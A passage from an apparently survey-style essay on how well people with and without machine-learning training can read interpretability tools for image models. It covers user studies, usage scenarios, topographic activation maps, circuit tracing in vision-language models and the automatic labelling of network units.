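Finally, the workers wrote a short label for each group they saw. A language model compared the labels by meaning, so that "dots" and "circles" counted as similar. The average similarity was 0.51 between labels for the same NeuroCartography group and 0.59 between labels for the same hand-picked group, compared with 0.30 between labels for different groups. The workers therefore described the same group in related but often different terms.

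This is good evidence that people can group and name channels for everyday images without training in machine learning. But the intruder could come from any part of the network, and an edge detector is easy to spot among dog faces. A cat-face channel from the same layer would have been a harder test, and more relevant to how the network tells classes apart. The workers also judged only how similar the pictures looked, so the study can't show that the network uses a group's channels in the same way.

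### What happens when people use a whole tool

The experiments above tested single judgements. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, studied ten people using a complete tool that the researchers had designed for users without deep-learning expertise. The tool shows groups of similar image patches, called concepts, rather than channels or layers. It estimates how much each concept raises or lowers a class score in InceptionV1.

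None of the ten participants had expertise in deep learning, but nine were graduate students in computer science and the other was a data analyst. Sessions averaged 86 minutes, including training. Most participants found the tool easy to understand, and they could say what similar classes had in common, such as white fur for Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies. A couple noticed, without being asked to look for errors, that some photographs labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers.

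They had more trouble when the results were surprising. Some concepts had no visible theme, and participants got stuck interpreting them. Three were puzzled by particular photographs. One asked why the letters of the word "police" counted against the class "police van", and another asked why a photograph could contain many concepts that favoured its class and still be misclassified. They couldn't answer such questions with the tool. An expert would at least have known what to try next, such as covering the letters and measuring the score.

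Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues evaluated *ChannelExplorer* with nine graduate students, whom they call expert users. All nine had taken a course in deep learning. Four were working with deep learning, two were studying computer science and three came from other fields. Each spent an hour with 25 photographs of sharks, cats and dogs.

The participants agreed on most tasks, but the tool may account for little of that agreement. Before seeing any of the network's activations, seven of the nine picked out one photograph of a white shark as one that might be confused with a tiger shark. When they later used the tool to find confusing images, seven chose that photograph. All nine also concluded that the two kinds of shark were the most easily confused classes, which most people would have guessed from the photographs.

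In the last task, participants had to find channels that were unhelpful for classification. Everyone chose channels from the bottom half of the tool's list, and removing them did not change the network's performance. But the tool sorts channels by how well they separate the classes, and the researchers already knew that most of a late layer's channels could be removed with almost no loss, so almost any choice from the bottom half would probably have passed.

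Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that using ChannelExplorer effectively takes a solid understanding of neural networks. Their study can't show how much difference that understanding makes, because all the participants had some training and nobody did the tasks without the tool.

### Why usage scenarios say little about other readers

Many papers demonstrate a tool with a usage scenario, a story in which an invented user makes a discovery. Huang and colleagues' paper has both scenarios and a user study, so the two can be compared. The invented user, Michael, knows little about AI. He studies the class "tiger cat", finds many concepts that make no sense, moves on quickly and discovers the mislabelled tigers. Some of the real participants also found the tigers, but the incomprehensible concepts slowed them down.

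The difference isn't surprising, because the people who write a scenario know the tool, choose the class and already know what there is to find, so they have Michael click on the right things. A scenario can show that a discovery is possible with the tool, but not how many readers would make it, how long it would take them or how many false discoveries they would also make.

This is part of a wider debate about visual analytics systems, which combine automatic analysis with interactive graphics. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems*, interviewed 24 researchers about reviewers' criticisms of their work, then asked 17 researchers how to respond. Two of the 17 said that usage scenarios "are not evaluation". Wu and colleagues consider scenarios legitimate, but much less convincing than tests with real experts in the tool's intended field.

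They also surveyed 30 papers from a leading visualisation conference in 2021. Twelve used scenarios with invented users. Another 22 observations, some from the same papers, involved real users, with an average of only 4.7 participants. Three papers compared their system with an alternative in a controlled experiment, and at most two of the 30 measured how well people performed a task. Most of the others relied on opinions or on insights that users reported.

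The samples are so small that even if all five participants in a study read a graph correctly, the share of similar readers who would do so could plausibly be as low as 55%. Reported opinions may also be biased, because participants may want to please the people who built the tool and, as one interviewee pointed out, authors might report only the favourable comments.

Controlled experiments are difficult here. Several interviewees told Wu and colleagues that there is often no fair alternative to compare a system with, and no standard set of tasks. For attribution graphs, though, researchers could create tasks with known answers. Kroeger and Bindschaedler, for example, trained a network to rely on coloured patches instead of the animals in the photographs. Researchers could give graphs of such a network and of a normal one to readers who don't know which is which, and count how often they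 find the shortcut and how often they report one that isn't there. Including both machine-learning researchers and experts on the animals would show which kind of knowledge helps more.

### Maps for beginners and circuits for experts

Researchers disagree about how much expertise readers should need. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) describes its pictures of a network as interpretable without machine learning expertise. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* relies on human experts to turn each attribution graph into a final circuit.

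A topographic map shows one layer as a coloured disc, similar to neuroscientists' maps of brain activity measured on the scalp. Krug and colleagues place units close together if they respond similarly to the same groups of images, then spread them out evenly. For each group of images, they colour a unit red if it is more active than its average across all groups and blue if it is less active. Each unit keeps its position from group to group, so readers can compare two groups by their colours.

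In one example, Krug and colleagues changed the label of 90% of the T-shirts in a test set of clothing pictures to "trouser", so the network's answers for these pictures counted as errors. The map for misclassified "trousers" looked very similar to the map for correctly classified T-shirts, a sign that the labels were wrong. Seeing this similarity takes no expertise. But the researchers knew where to look because they had planted the error, and they didn't test the maps on other readers.

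Krug and colleagues' other interpretations are harder to make. The clothing maps all had a white area in the same place, which means the units there responded alike to every group. They concluded that the network was larger than it needed to be or had problems in training, such as units stuck at zero. A reader would have to know about ReLU to work this out from the colours.

In another example, maps of an early layer of VGG16 differed more between portraits grouped into seven racial categories than between portraits grouped at random. Krug and colleagues interpret this as racial bias in the network's internal representation, but warn that an application built on the network won't necessarily be biased. A beginner could easily miss this distinction. Krug and colleagues write that gaining useful insight from the maps "requires practice", and recommend starting with toy examples.

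The experts in the vision-language work have a much larger task. A pruned graph usually has fewer than 2,000 features, and the experts have to work out what each relevant one responds to, merge those with similar functions and draw a simpler graph. General examples were not always enough to show what a feature responds to. To understand a graph for a picture of a sea otter, the researchers collected 30 more sea otter pictures and checked which features responded to them. They report that this made the features much easier to interpret.

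Some of the decisions are hard even for them. For example, given a picture of "1 + 2", the model has features that respond to the numeral 3, and it is hard to tell from the examples whether such a feature takes part in the addition or only represents the result. The maps showing where the model looks in an image are also often hard to read, and sometimes don't highlight the relevant region.

The researchers also used their graphs to explain why the model says that a hand with six fingers has five. They concluded that features for ordinary hands activate features for "five" strongly enough to outweigh those for "six". A lay reader could follow this explanation once someone had drawn the circuit. Finding the circuit among hundreds of features is much harder, and another expert might group those features differently. The researchers call a circuit annotated by humans the most accurate kind available,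 but they admit that the manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

The two positions are therefore compatible. Beginners can compare finished pictures and notice what looks odd, as the participants in the studies above did. For both coloured discs and graphs, it takes more knowledge to make the picture and work out what an odd feature means.

### Automatic labels

Manual labelling works for a class graph with a few dozen channels, but not for the millions of features in a large transcoder. The usual alternative is to give a language model the examples that activate a unit most and ask it what they have in common. For an image classifier, the labelling model has to accept images. Once the nodes are labelled, the model can be given all the labels in a graph and suggest which nodes to merge.

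To score a label, researchers can hide the unit's activations and have a second model predict them from the label alone. In one version, the model predicts how strongly each example activates the unit, and researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In another version, which takes less compute, the model predicts only which examples activate the unit. Both versions resemble the test by Borowski and colleagues, but use a model instead of human participants and a label instead of pictures.

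The score depends heavily on the test examples. Suppose a channel responds to fur, but the labelling model labels it "dog". Of 50 photographs that activate the channel, 45 show dogs. Of 50 random photographs that don't activate it, 4 show dogs, all short-haired. Someone who relied on the label would be right about 45 of the first set and 46 of the second, for a score of 91%.

| Test photographs | Activate the channel? | Prediction from "dog" | Correct |
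|---|---|---|---|
| 45 furry dogs | Yes | Yes | 45 |
| 5 other furry animals | Yes | No | 0 |
| 4 short-haired dogs | No | Yes | 0 |
| 46 photographs without dogs or fur | No | No | 46 |

The label is wrong, but it scores well because most of the furry things in the test are dogs. If the test contained only short-haired dogs and other furry animals, the label would be wrong for every photograph. Someone who knows the subject has to think of these harder examples. People had the same problem in the experiment with the covered squares, where they could often recognise the right kind of photograph but not the part that mattered.

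Another option is to compare automatic labels with human ones, but people don't fully agree with each other, as the labels in Park and colleagues' study showed. We can reasonably expect a model's labels to match people's labels at most about as closely as people's labels match each other. Even that much agreement wouldn't show that the labels were right, because a model and a person can make the same mistake when given the same misleading examples.

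Cost is another obstacle for models that accept images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes current methods of automatic interpretation as too expensive and therefore does not use them. Even without them, collecting the examples for a single graph with about 1,000 features took 20 hours on one GPU.

A language model can also help to find unexpected features. A researcher could ask one which labels in a tench graph have nothing to do with fish, much as SpurLens uses GPT-4 to suggest objects. This would probably flag the hands. It would also flag channels for straight edges and blurred backgrounds, which appear in many graphs and don't mean much. Someone who knows the network would have to separate these from the meaningful ones.

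Automation could thus take over most of the naming and much of the grouping, which people already do fairly well without training. People would still have to choose thresholds and think of tests that a wrong label would fail. They would also need ablation, because even a correct label doesn't show whether a node affects the answer.
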